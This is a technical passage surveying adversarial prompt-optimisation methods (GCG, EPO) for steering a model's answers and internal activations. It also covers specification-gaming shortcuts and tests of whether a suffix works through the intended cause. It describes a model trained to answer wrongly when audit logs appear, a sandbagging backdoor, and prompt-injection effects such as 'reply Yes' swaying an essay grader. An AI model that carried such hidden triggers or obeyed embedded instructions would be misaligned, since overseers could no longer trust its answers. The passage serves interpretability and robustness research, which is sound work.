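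A floor is also easier to choose than a weight, because the designer can set it directly to the result they want. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest one that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy. They then used a method that raises the weight while the average is below 70% and lowers it while the average is above 70%. This method reached the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, with 84% accuracy.

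This Lagrangian approach is less useful for choosing between A, B and C. With C at 14, no weight favours B, so adjusting the weight would probably make the search alternate between A and C. Ramirez and colleagues had the same trouble with the cosine problem and had to damp the adjustments. For a token search, it is easier to discard candidates below the floor, because the search already runs the model on every candidate and can compute both scores. If every candidate fails, as may happen at the start of the search, the program can keep the one closest to the floor.

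Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for firm requirements and penalties for preferences. In the season example, representing cold is a requirement and readable text is a preference, so it makes sense to set a floor on the projection and add a mild fluency penalty.

The program can search in two stages, first finding a suffix with a high enough projection, then improving the answer score while rejecting suffixes whose projection falls below that floor. Without the floor, the second stage could undo the first. Starting with the answer is riskier because the search may settle on "reply Winter", and changing one token at a time from there could lose the answer before the model represents cold any more strongly.

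ADAPT, the hybrid search by Cardoso and colleagues, introduces its fluency penalty gradually. The weight at step $t$ is

$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_{\max}}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

so it rises most steeply at step $t_{\text{mid}}$, and $k$ controls how abruptly. In their experiments the maximum was 3. The user can also set a threshold below which text incurs no penalty. The search can therefore pass through gibberish early on, when a strict penalty might block its route to a better suffix.

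**Multiplication.** When Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that would activate two latents at once, they replaced the sum with a formula that rewards balance:

$$\left(x^{0.1} + y^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Activations of 4 and 4 give 4,096, 7 and 1 give about 2,840, and 8 and 0 give only 8, although each pair sums to 8. The method worked for some pairs of latents. For example, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" for a pair in which one latent responded to Marvel films and the other to magnets. Other pairs couldn't be active together.

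For one-word answers, a simple combined score is the target's probability multiplied by the projection. A scores 0.48, B scores 1.29 and C scores 0.19, or 0.45 if its projection is 14. This score needs no weight, and changing the projection's units multiplies every score by the same amount. But the projection must be positive, and the results depend on where its zero is set. The product also has no upper limit, so C would score highest if its projection exceeded 40.

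The program can keep the **Pareto front**, which is every suffix that no other suffix beats on both scores, and leave the choice to the designer, who reads A, B and C and picks B. This adds little work, because the program can record both scores as it tests each candidate. However, someone has to read the results, and the front may contain many near-copies.

None of these methods tests whether the representation causes the answer. A suffix that combined "reply Winter" with a few words about frost might have a log-probability of -0.05 and a projection of 2. It would score higher than B under any weighted sum with a positive $\lambda$ and would satisfy the same caps and floors, even if the words about frost had no effect on the answer.

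### The fluency term

The penalty on unlikely text can rule out word salad. Suppose the unlikelihood $U$ is 4 for A and B and 11 for C, which has a projection of 14. With $\mu = 0.5$, B beats C whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.54, so weights between 0.26 and 0.54 select B again. The penalty doesn't help against A, because "reply Winter" is good English.

The usual measure of unlikelihood is the average cross-entropy per token, $U$. Thompson and colleagues measured it with Pythia-12B on 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. They treated anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^U$, so a cross-entropy of 6 is a perplexity of about 400. The program can use a separate model to measure fluency, provided it has the same tokeniser. Thompson and colleagues found that using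 larger models for this produced prompts that were easier for people to understand.

A word repeated many times is very predictable, so low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee fluent text. Graham and colleagues therefore considered only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. To check the measure, they asked five people to rate 80 rewritten sentences, and the ratings closely followed cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94). The sentences came from four methods whose fluency varied widely, so the measure may be less reliable for comparing two reasonably fluent suffixes. Graham and colleagues also warn that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and depends on which model computes it.

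Applying a fluency limit only after the search can rule out every output. In the task where the search rewrites one sentence of a short story, none of GCG's outputs fell within the allowed range of 3 to 9. But a strong fluency penalty during the search lowered GCG's activations in tests by Cardoso and colleagues.

They also argue that fluency matters less when the target is an activation. Many mechanisms can change a model's output, and asking for fluent text may exclude some of the stranger ones, whereas an activation score already specifies what should change inside the model. By that argument, a combined objective includes a fluency term mainly because of the answer score.

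### EPO

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a range of compromises between fluency and another score. For a prompt $x$, it maximises

$$L_\mu(x) = f(x) - \mu\, U(x)$$

for several values of $\mu$ at once. The score $f$ can be a neuron's activation, a projection or the margin of a chosen next token. EPO could also use a combined score, such as $\log p_t + \lambda a$, but Thompson and colleagues tested outputs and activations separately.

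The algorithm keeps a population of prompts, one for each value of $\mu$. At each iteration it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the objective for every prompt and shortlists replacement tokens at each position, as GCG does.
2. It makes several variants of each prompt, each with one token changed.
3. It scores all the variants and, for each value of $\mu$, keeps the one with the highest $L_\mu$.

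The same variant can fill several places in the population. Thompson and colleagues found that requiring a different variant in each place worked substantially worse. With a single prompt and $\mu = 0$, EPO is the same as GCG.

EPO often gets stuck, so it restarts periodically. Each restart picks a fluency weight at random and keeps only the prompt that scores best under it. The front was worse immediately after a restart, but within ten iterations it was typically substantially better than before at every level of fluency.

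For Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 tokens, initially random |
| Population | 8 |
| Fluency weights | 0.1 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale |
| Variants per prompt | 32 |
| Shortlist at each position | 512 tokens |
| Iterations | 300 |
| Restart | Every 30 iterations, with a weight from 0.667 to 6 |

A run therefore tests 76,800 variants. It took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

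Their search for prompts that make the model say "dog", with the word banned from the prompt, shows the trade-off. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" had a perplexity of 72 and a margin of -1.58. Changing the last word to "your" raised the perplexity only to 91 and the margin to 0.97, enough to make "dog" the most likely next token. The highest margin, 4.62, came from gibberish with a perplexity of 18,840. Both of these prompts make the model say "dog" under greedy decoding, so the gibberish has no advantage if that is the only aim.

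Results varied between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron, changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who ran the search once might have concluded that no fluent prompt activated the neuron. Since activations below 5 often came from unrelated text, a run that stayed below 5 could also have suggested the wrong concept.

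EPO selects prompts by weighted sums, so it would normally discard an unsupported suffix like B, however many weights the population covers. Recording every variant and computing the front afterwards would preserve B if the search tested it.

Later comparisons give conflicting results for EPO. Graham and colleagues found that it produced higher activations than GCG for 92% of latents when they counted only text between 3 and 9. Without the limit, EPO's outputs still averaged 3.3 times the strongest activation in ordinary text, compared with 2.2 times for GCG. But Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents. The results probably differ because Graham and colleagues gave GCG a population of one, while Cardoso and colleagues let it improve six prompts independently and counted the best. EPO's population tends to fill up with small variations on one prompt, so it benefits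 less from its size.

Changing one token at a time also makes it hard to reach fluent text, because when a useful word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone may make the prompt worse. Graham and colleagues tried to fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite EPO's candidates every 50 iterations. On the stories, this version changed the next word more than plain EPO did in 69% of cases, counting only text between 3 and 9.

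### The nearest comparisons

No controlled study appears to have compared answer-only, activation-only and combined objectives on one-word answers. Akar compared a fixed German phrase with an activation target using the same search, but the comparison concerned the language of whole replies and did not include a combined objective.

One experiment by Graham and colleagues comes closer. They trained a model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions when a system log in the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. They first used EPO to search for text that would raise the probability of wrong answers, but it never found anything resembling the audit logs. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to detect those logs, and used the probe's direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the real logs and produced wrong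 answers nearly 100% of the time.

This is good evidence that an activation target can succeed where an answer target fails. But the probe was trained on examples of the logs the search was meant to find, so the second search had much more information. The experiment also didn't test whether adding the answer score would have helped.

*Dreaming Vectors*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, does compare an answer-only objective with a combined one, but it optimises a vector instead of tokens. The experiment uses an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Gradient descent looks for a vector $v$ that makes the oracle give a chosen one-word answer. The loss, which should be as small as possible, is

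$$L = \max(0,\; -\log p_t - 0.01) + 5\,(\|v\| - 1)^2$$

The first term is a hinge loss that falls to zero once the answer's probability exceeds 99%, which caps the answer score. The second term keeps the vector's length close to 1. This penalty is only for numerical stability, since the oracle rescales its input anyway.

In one test, the question was what group of animals the model was thinking about, and the target was "Bird". The author then added the vector, multiplied by 300, to the activations of Gemma 2 9B and asked the model to name five animals. It listed sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal and wren.

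A combined version also penalised how far the vector moved the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts, measured as a mean squared difference. From the vectors that passed the 99% threshold, the author chose the one with the smallest difference, an $\varepsilon$-constraint approach. The difference fell from 52 to 1.5. The oracle's confidence in "Bird" stayed as high, but Gemma now listed dog, cat, elephant, giraffe and lion.

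The two vectors got nearly the same answer score but had completely different effects on the model, so the activation term made a difference. The result held in three attempts with birds, but the method was much less reliable for other concepts. The term also penalised any change in activations, whereas the cold term rewards a particular change. A vector can take any value, so the answer and the activations may be easier to separate with a vector than with a suffix made of real tokens.

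A proper test would search for the same one-word answers with all three objectives, using the same model, starting suffixes and number of candidates. It would also need many runs of each objective, given how much EPO's 60 runs varied.

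## Shortcuts that raise the score without the intended cause

Caps, floors and fluency penalties constrain the scores a suffix must reach, but not how it reaches them. A suffix can therefore satisfy the objective as written but not as its designer meant it, a problem researchers call specification gaming. Blocking one shortcut often leads the search to the next easiest one, so it helps to know in advance what that might be.

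### Naming the answer

The answer score rewards whatever makes "Winter" likely, and a model is often more likely to produce a word that is already in its prompt. When Thompson and colleagues banned "dog" from prompts meant to produce it, in upper or lower case and inside longer words, the search found prompts with related words. Three began with "animaux", French for "animals", and the four with the highest margins began with "canine". A related word wasn't always needed. For the target "grand", one fairly readable prompt about a retail centre ended with "speaks during its", presumably because "grand opening" often comes next.

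Graham and colleagues read the rewritten sentences for 20 of their short stories. The target word appeared in eight of the sentences from EPO and eight from GCG, but in only two from the version of EPO that has GPT-4o rewrite its candidates. Other shortcuts were rarer, with at most two cases in 20 for any method. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash", meaning hasty, but EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which fits the skin condition instead. In another story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm, and the likely next word changed from "secure" to "vulnerable".

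In the season example, a ban on "winter" still allows "wintry", the French "hiver", "W-i-n-t-e-r" and "the season after autumn". The ban should apply to the suffix as text, with spaces and punctuation removed, because the search can otherwise build the word from fragments such as "win" and "ter". This catches more but also excludes unrelated text. For example, a case-insensitive ban on "AI" rules out "said" and "email".

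A list of banned synonyms and translations helps, but it will never be complete, and a long enough list will include "frost". Frost does hint at winter, and the designer wants to allow it only because it is also about cold. The designer therefore has to decide before the search which hints are acceptable. In this example, a workable rule might allow words for temperature and weather but not for seasons, months or holidays.

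### Giving an instruction

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so an instruction is one of the most reliable ways to get a particular word. If the designer bans "winter" from the prompt, the search may find "name the coldest season". The model probably represents cold when it reads that, so the activation score rises as well, but the model is answering a question about the coldest season instead of the best one.

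Graham and colleagues saw such shortcuts when they tried to recover the hidden triggers in models. Some prompts added a new question before the original one, such as "atherosclerosis and diabetes and cancer all" followed by a blank to fill in. Others set a new task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". Both kinds of prompt raised the score because the model stopped answering the original question.

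One remedy is to restrict the suffix to statements, without question marks or verbs such as "name", "reply" or "ignore". A second model could also read each promising suffix on its own and flag any request. The search might still find a statement that works as a request, such as "People always choose the coldest one." No grammatical rule would exclude that, so the designer also needs to try the suffix on other questions to see what else it changes.

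### The same answer to every question

If every question in the search has the target "Winter", a suffix can score well by making "Winter" more likely whatever the question. Earlier work on factual questions found the same problem. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) used fill-in-the-blank templates such as "[X] used to communicate in [Mask]", where a person's name normally replaces the X and the model supplies the language. When the paper replaced the name with "N/A" or left it out, the model had no basis for choosing a language, but its probabilities still strongly favoured certain answers. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) applied a similar test to several kinds of prompt, including those from AutoPrompt.

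*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* treats equal probabilities for all answers as ideal when the subject is missing. The same test is easy to run on a finished suffix, but a suffix about frost should make "Winter" more likely even without a question. A preference for "Winter" therefore isn't enough to reject the suffix.

Control questions, whose answers should stay the same, give a clearer result. The designer can put them into the objective:

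$$J_c(s) = \log p_t(q, s) - \gamma \sum_{c} \max\big(0,\ \log p_t(c, s) - \log p_t(c)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the main question, $c$ runs over the control questions, $p_t(c)$ is the probability of "Winter" on control question $c$ with no suffix, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the suffix makes "Winter" more likely on a control question.

Suppose the control question is "Which season has the longest days?", and the probability of "Winter" starts at 6% on the main question and 1% on the control. The suffix "Reply Winter" raises these to 58% and 50%. With $\gamma = 1$, it gains 2.27 on the main question and loses 3.91 on the control, so it scores worse than no suffix. A sentence about frost that raises the probability to 58% on the main question but only to 2% on the control has a net gain of 1.58.

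If the control questions are all about colours and capital cities, the search can still find a suffix that raises the probability of "Winter" whenever the question contains the word "season". Some control questions should therefore be about seasons, with answers that don't depend on taste.

### Formatting and wording

A suffix can also imitate the layout of a text in which the target answer would come next. It might look like a completed quiz in which the coldest option is always correct, or like the end of the user's message followed by the start of a reply. Excluding the template's control tokens doesn't prevent this, because ordinary characters can still spell "Assistant:" or "Final answer:". Allowing only letters, spaces, commas and full stops removes most of these imitations. The search may then find a suffix that describes the layout in words, such as "the answer key lists the coldest",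 but this is easier for a reader to spot.

Activation scores can reward formatting too. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma 3 models answering multiple-choice questions. They varied the answer order and the label style ("A.", "(A)" or "A:"), and measured how strongly each feature depended on the correct option's letter, the template, the answer order, and the topic or length of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top 20% for dependence on any of these.

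In an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method that picks out features that predict wrong answers, 95.5% of the features used failed the test. The test is strict, because a feature fails if it ranks in the top 20% on any of the four measures. If the measures were independent, about 59% of all features would fail (1 − 0.8⁴), so HalluSAE's features still look worse than average.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then changed the activations of features that had passed. This moved the margin between right and wrong answers more than changing random features did, but it rarely changed the answer. The direction of the effect also varied with the template and the order of the answers. A search that used such a feature as an activation score with a single template might therefore find a suffix whose effect depends on that template.

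A search that uses only one wording of the question may find a suffix that depends on that wording. Averaging over paraphrases helps, but the suffix may then depend on something the paraphrases share, such as ending with a request for brevity. The paraphrases held back for testing should therefore differ in length, word order and punctuation as well as vocabulary.

### Making the activation longer

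An activation's projection onto a direction equals the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between them. A suffix can therefore raise the cold score by lengthening the activation, which also increases its projections onto many unrelated directions. This is easy to check by comparing the activation's length, or its projections onto a hundred random directions, with and without the suffix.

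When Thompson and colleagues searched along random directions, they normalised each activation before projecting it, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the numbers within that single activation, as in the normalisation step inside many models, doubling the activation doesn't change the score.

The search can then raise the score by shrinking everything except cold, as with $(1, 0)$ in the earlier table of two-number activations. Setting limits on both the projection and the cosine avoids this. Of the five activations in that table, only the target, $(4, 2)$, has a projection between 3 and 6 and a cosine of at least 0.8.

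### Activating the feature without the concept

A suffix may move the activation by the right amount in the right direction without making the model represent cold, because the direction may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A "cold" direction might also respond to runny noses, unfriendly people and unsolved crimes, so a suffix that mentions all three could score higher than a sentence about frost.

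The "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B shows how a search can exploit this kind of response. The neuron also reacts to "so if" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". The search stacked such phrases in strings like "i.e. for example", "example f.ie." and "for EX'd example". A prompt ending in "for EX'd example" reached an activation of 8.85, compared with 5.37 to 7.64 for the prompts that Thompson and colleagues list under ordinary phrases. They suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more of them are present. The surrounding words differed between these prompts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of stacking. The highest activation, 10.16, came from a prompt that ended with just "example," after a run of gibberish.

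In this case the stacked phrases at least have related meanings. Another neuron, in layer 3 of the same model, responded even at its highest activations to words for components such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:", and to the word "depending", so a high score would be weak evidence of which of these the prompt contained. Thompson and colleagues warn that the most activating prompts may not represent what a neuron normally does.

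The search can also produce repetition, depending on where the program measures the activation. Cardoso and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that responds only to the token "foo" and is measured at the last token of the prompt. A beam search that can only add tokens at the end would converge on "foo foo foo". If the season search measured cold at the end of the suffix, it might produce "frost frost frost". Measuring at the template tokens after the suffix makes this less likely, because the repeated word has to affect a later position.

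There is some evidence that the problem is milder for sparse-autoencoder features, since developers train the autoencoder so that each feature ideally responds to a single thing. In the ratings that Cardoso and colleagues collected, prompts with higher activations were usually easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.65 for GCG). The vast majority of prompts that activated a feature more than any passage of ordinary text were interpretable.

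However, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a search can change these features without changing the topic. They adapted GCG to replace or add a single token in a short text, such as a business headline or a positive film review, and this was often enough to switch a chosen feature on or off. They also trained linear probes on the model's ordinary activations to test whether the topic or sentiment could still be read from them. After the change, the probes' error rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across three models and three datasets of headlines, film reviews and texts about art.

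Replacing a word with a synonym also changed about 30% of the active features, but never switched the ones Li and colleagues were tracking, so the targeted changes came from the search and not just from rewording. But their probes detected only broad categories, such as whether a headline was about business, and may have missed a change in a narrower concept. A season search could likewise switch on a "cold" feature with one odd token while the rest of the activation still reflects a beach holiday.

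A partial remedy is to build two cold directions from separate sets of texts, one for the search and one for checking the result. If the suffix moves only the first, it probably relies on a peculiarity of that direction. Adding the second direction to the objective would make the objective harder to exploit, but the designer would then need a third for the check.

### Moving an activation that doesn't affect the answer

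A feature can represent cold accurately and still have no influence on whether the model says "Winter". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to what is in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. The paper starts with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the token vectors the model uses to compute its final logits. The 20 tokens with the highest results are the ones the direction appears to promote.

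The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating words that are among these 20 tokens. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature while the model reads "In my experience," raises the likelihood of one of the 20 tokens.

A feature from layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering weakly with it had no visible effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

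Few features scored high on both measures. In the two Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, input features typically appeared in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. A cold direction from an early layer may therefore only detect words about cold. A suffix full of such words would then get a high activation score without making the model more likely to answer "Winter".

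Adding the answer score doesn't fix this, because one token can raise that score while a different token raises the other. It is better to reject directions that have little effect on the output before starting the search. In Arad and colleagues' tests, requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The average number of related words per steered continuation, initially between 0.5 and 0.6, then rose by about 0.4.

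### Counting the answer twice

Choosing a direction because it affects the output creates the opposite risk, that the direction may represent the answer word. If it does, the activation score measures the same thing as the answer score and gives no separate evidence about the cause.

The extreme case is easy to calculate for a "Yes" or "No" question. Without constants, the logit gap is $g = \Delta \cdot h$, where $\Delta = w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$ and $h$ is the final normalised activation. If the activation score is the projection onto $\Delta$, then

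$$a = \frac{\Delta \cdot h}{\|\Delta\|} = \frac{g}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad g + \lambda a = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\|\Delta\|}\right) g$$

The combined objective is the logit gap multiplied by a constant. In the earlier example, $\Delta$ was $(0, 3)$ and $h$ was $(5, 0.5)$, so the gap is 1.5 and the projection is 0.5. With $\lambda = 3$, the objective is twice the gap. For every positive $\lambda$, suffixes rank in the same order as they would by the logit gap alone.

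A direction usually overlaps with $\Delta$ only in part. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 whose cosine with $\Delta$ is $c$, and let $u$ be the part of $v$ at right angles to $\Delta$. Then

$$a = v \cdot h = c\,\frac{g}{\|\Delta\|} + u \cdot h$$

The first term repeats information already in the answer, so only the second can provide new information. With $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, the cosine is 0.6, and the activation score is $0.2g$ plus 0.8 times the first number in $h$. A suffix that raises the gap by 6 and changes nothing else also raises the activation score by 1.2. The designer would see both scores improve and might wrongly take the rise in the activation score as evidence for the intended cause.

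Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the same overlap for a different purpose. For a feature with activation $A$ and direction $d$, they calculate

$$A\, d \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

where the two $u$ vectors belong to the correct answer and its strongest rival. A large value means that the feature pushes directly towards one of the answers, which makes it a good candidate for an experiment on changing them. Someone who wants an independent activation score should do the reverse and avoid directions with a large overlap.

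In the season example, the designer can apply the logit lens to the cold direction and read the top 20 tokens. If they include "Winter" and " winter", the direction probably measures the answer. This can happen even if the texts used to build the direction contain no season names, because an activation late in the model reflects the words it is about to predict, and after a description of frost one of those words may well be "winter". Adding a suitable fixed ending to each text can help. Li and colleagues used "The previous sentence is about" to bring out the topic, but that ending would be a poor choice here because it prompts the model to name the season.

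Subtracting the overlapping part, so that the program scores only $u \cdot h$, removes the repetition exactly if the activations come from the last layer. At earlier layers it does so only approximately, because later layers can turn some other direction into the word "Winter". Middle layers are less exposed to this problem, but Arad and colleagues found that features in those layers scored low on both measures, so a direction taken from them may have little direct effect on the answer.

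The designer could also list the four seasons as lettered options and ask for a letter, so that the answer token is "C" instead of "Winter". Research that Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite suggests that models choose an option's content before converting it into a letter. If so, a direction for cold has no obvious reason to overlap with the vector for "C". Each season's letter should change between prompts, because otherwise the search can find prompts that simply favour "C".

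### What optimised prompts look like inside the model

The most detailed evidence on how searched-for prompts work comes from Melamed and colleagues. They started with ordinary prompts and used GCG to find a replacement for each that would lead to similar continuations. For a natural prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$, the program samples $n$ continuations $d_i$ from the natural prompt and minimises

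$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They ran the search on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and on a small model they trained on children's stories. The small model's tokens were whole words, which made its prompts easier to read.

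For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ending "glanced dancers." Deleting the string's final full stop gave a KL divergence of 16.2 from the intact string, while deleting "Bee", the next most important token, gave 2.8. The full stop was also the most important token in the natural sentence, at 14.8, but "Tom" mattered there too, at 7.7. Nouns were the most common type of token overall in both kinds of prompt.

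Optimised prompts used rarer tokens than natural prompts in the two models whose training text was available. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned these rare tokens poorly, so the tokens could produce a stronger signal during the search. A designer could exclude the rarest tokens, but the search would probably still find strange combinations of common ones.

Optimised and natural prompts also produced different activations. At each layer, a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy from a few values at the last token. Similar classifiers performed near chance at distinguishing natural prompts from other natural prompts or from random ones, so the difference isn't just that optimised prompts are gibberish.

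But a difference in activations needn't explain the output. Melamed and colleagues zeroed the activation values that best distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones, then checked how many of the model's top 10 predictions remained. In most layers the damage was about the same for both kinds of prompt, so optimised prompts don't depend especially heavily on those values.

They also converted the activations at every layer into next-token predictions and compared each optimised prompt with its natural counterpart. In models trained to follow instructions, the two sets of predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged gradually in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. An answer score measures only the final output, where the prompts look alike. An activation score in the middle layers could distinguish them, which is a good reason to include one. The result may not carry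 over fully to one-word answers, because the search optimised prompts to match whole continuations.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-generated and human prompts with similar outputs produce different patterns of attention and activation. They suggested that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic part of the model. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) studied six models and found machine-generated prompts less mysterious. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output. Some of the other tokens could be removed with little effect, probably because the search had to fill a fixed number of places. The rest were either filler, which unrelated tokens could replace, or keywords loosely related to the output. Some of the same changes had similar effects on natural text.

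A strange suffix may therefore contain an ordinary hint. For the season example, it makes sense to delete the tokens one by one and read what is left. If "wintry" and a full stop produce the whole effect, the suffix is a case of naming the answer. In a chat model, the closing template tokens come after the suffix, so the suffix's last token may matter less than in these experiments.

### When a shortcut is a useful result

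Whether a shortcut counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the search. Someone who wants to know whether a representation of cold leads the model to say "Winter" learns nothing about that from the prompt "reply Winter". Someone testing robustness cares less about how the prompt produced the answer than about whether the model should have resisted it. Following a user's instruction is normal behaviour, but a model grading an essay shows a weakness if it answers "Yes" because the essay contains "reply Yes".

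A prompt that fails at its intended purpose can still reveal something useful. Graham and colleagues found that one of their specially trained models could be made to give wrong answers by text beginning "Japanese women embody and project strength and", which had no obvious connection to the model's password. The search did not recover the password, but it showed that the bad behaviour could appear without it.

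Graham and colleagues argue that shortcuts can also reveal what a feature responds to. One feature in their tests had a misleading description in a public database. EPO's prompts showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1", while GPT-4o, working from the description and sample passages, wrote prompts that activated it much less. Someone who wanted prompts about the described concept would consider EPO's a shortcut, but they also showed that the description was wrong.

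An activation target specifies what should change inside the model, as Cardoso and colleagues argue, but Li and colleagues' one-token changes show that this doesn't guarantee a change in meaning. When the aim is to explain a model, an activation score therefore needs the same scrutiny as an answer score.

Graham and colleagues inspected outputs by hand to separate informative shortcuts from meaningless ones. This takes judgement, so it is best to set the rules for separating them beforehand and publish them with the results. If the search is allowed to put the target word in the prompt, a 90% success rate could mean only that the model is repeating a word from its prompt.

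## Testing whether a prompt works through the intended cause

A designer can reject the suffix "reply Winter" just by reading it, but can't tell by reading a sentence about frost whether it works through the intended cause or a shortcut. To find out, the designer has to change something else, such as the question or the model's activations, and compare the new answer with what each explanation predicts.

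The table shows invented results for both suffixes. The first tests need only the model's replies, but the tests that remove a direction need access to its weights.

| What the experimenter measures | No suffix | Frost suffix | "Reply Winter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Winter" on the original question | 6% | 58% | 58% |
| "Winter" on new paraphrases | 7% | 49% | 57% |
| "Spring" on "In which season do tulips bloom?" | 96% | 93% | 38% |
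| The new name for winter, after renaming the seasons | 8% | 44% | 11% |
| A cold-weather activity, on "How would you spend a free day?" | 9% | 35% | 10% |
| "Winter" on "Which season is worst?" | 45% | 66% | 80% |
| "Winter" on the original question, cold direction removed | 6% | 14% | 54% |
| "Winter" on the original question, random direction removed | 6% | 57% | 58% |
| "Spring" on the tulip question, cold direction removed | 96% | 92% | 37% |

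### Fresh samples and paraphrases

If the search scored suffixes by counting sampled replies, the winner's score is partly luck. Suppose 100 suffixes each make the model say "Winter" half the time, and the program runs each one 20 times. The best will most likely score 75% or 80%, then about 50% on a fresh set of runs. If the search used the model's probabilities instead, rerunning the same prompt gives the same number, so the designer needs to test the suffix with new wordings of the prompt.

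Wording can greatly change a model's answer even without a suffix. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that Qwen3-235B's probability of answering "apple" was 97% after "Name a word" but only 2.4% after "Pick a random word". For Llama 3.1 405B, it was 88.5% after "A fruit:" and 1.6% after "Name a fruit." Each paraphrase therefore needs its own measurement without the suffix, or the designer may credit the suffix with an answer that the wording produced.

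A suffix that depends on one exact wording would fall back to about 7% on the paraphrases. Neither suffix in the table does. An instruction works under almost any wording, so this test can't distinguish an instruction from the intended cause.

### Control questions

Frost on the windows doesn't affect when tulips flower. If the suffix works by making the model represent cold, the model should still answer "Spring" to the tulip question. An instruction to reply "Winter" should often override the right answer, and in the table the probability of "Spring" falls from 96% to 38%.

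A good control question has an answer that the intended cause gives no reason to change. Some questions about seasons don't meet this condition. For example, the answer to "What season is it now?" should change after a sentence about frost, because frost is evidence about the time of year.

The designer should record logits as well as answers, because an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the suffix had no effect. If "Spring" starts with a much higher logit than "Winter", the suffix can reduce the difference by several logits and the model will still answer "Spring".

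### Reordered and renamed options

If the question lists its options, a suffix may favour a position in the list over a particular season. Suppose the model has to choose between "A" and "B", with winter as option A. The gap between the two letters' logits combines a preference for the season, $s$, with a preference for the letter, $b$. Swapping the seasons reverses the sign of $s$ only:

$$g_1 = b + s, \qquad g_2 = b - s, \qquad s = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{2}$$

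If the gaps are 2.5 and -0.5, then $s$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 1. The designer then compares these values with those for the same question without the suffix. If only $b$ has changed, the suffix has made the model more likely to pick the first option, an effect unrelated to winter.

The question can also give the seasons invented names, for instance by saying that people on an island call them "dax", "wug", "fep" and "zill". If the model is answering from a representation of cold, it should choose "zill", the name for winter. A suffix that only raises the probability of the token "Winter" should leave the probability of "zill" unchanged, as the instruction mostly does in the table. A capable model might translate the instruction and answer "zill" anyway, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

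### Related open questions

A representation of cold should affect more than answers about seasons. When the model is asked how it would spend a free day, the frost suffix should make it mention skating or hot chocolate more often. The instruction should either not change the activities or produce the reply "Winter". Whoever counts the cold-weather activities shouldn't know which replies came with a suffix.

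It also helps to reverse the question. In the table, the frost suffix also makes "Winter" more likely as the worst season, raising its probability from 45% to 66%. The suffix probably makes the model more likely to name winter whether it is asked for the best season or the worst, rather than making it prefer winter. This is compatible with the designer's aim, which was only for a representation of cold to lead to the word "Winter", but it is evidence against a claim that the suffix changed the model's preferences.

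### Random directions and ordinary text

A suffix can raise the probability of "Winter" by confusing the model. If confusion spread the probability evenly over the four seasons, "Winter" would go from 6% to 25% without any representation of cold. To measure this effect, the designer can search for suffixes that move the activations along random directions as far as the frost suffix moves them along its own, then check how the answer changes. If these suffixes typically raise "Winter" to 20%, only the part of the frost suffix's effect above 20% needs an explanation specific to frost.

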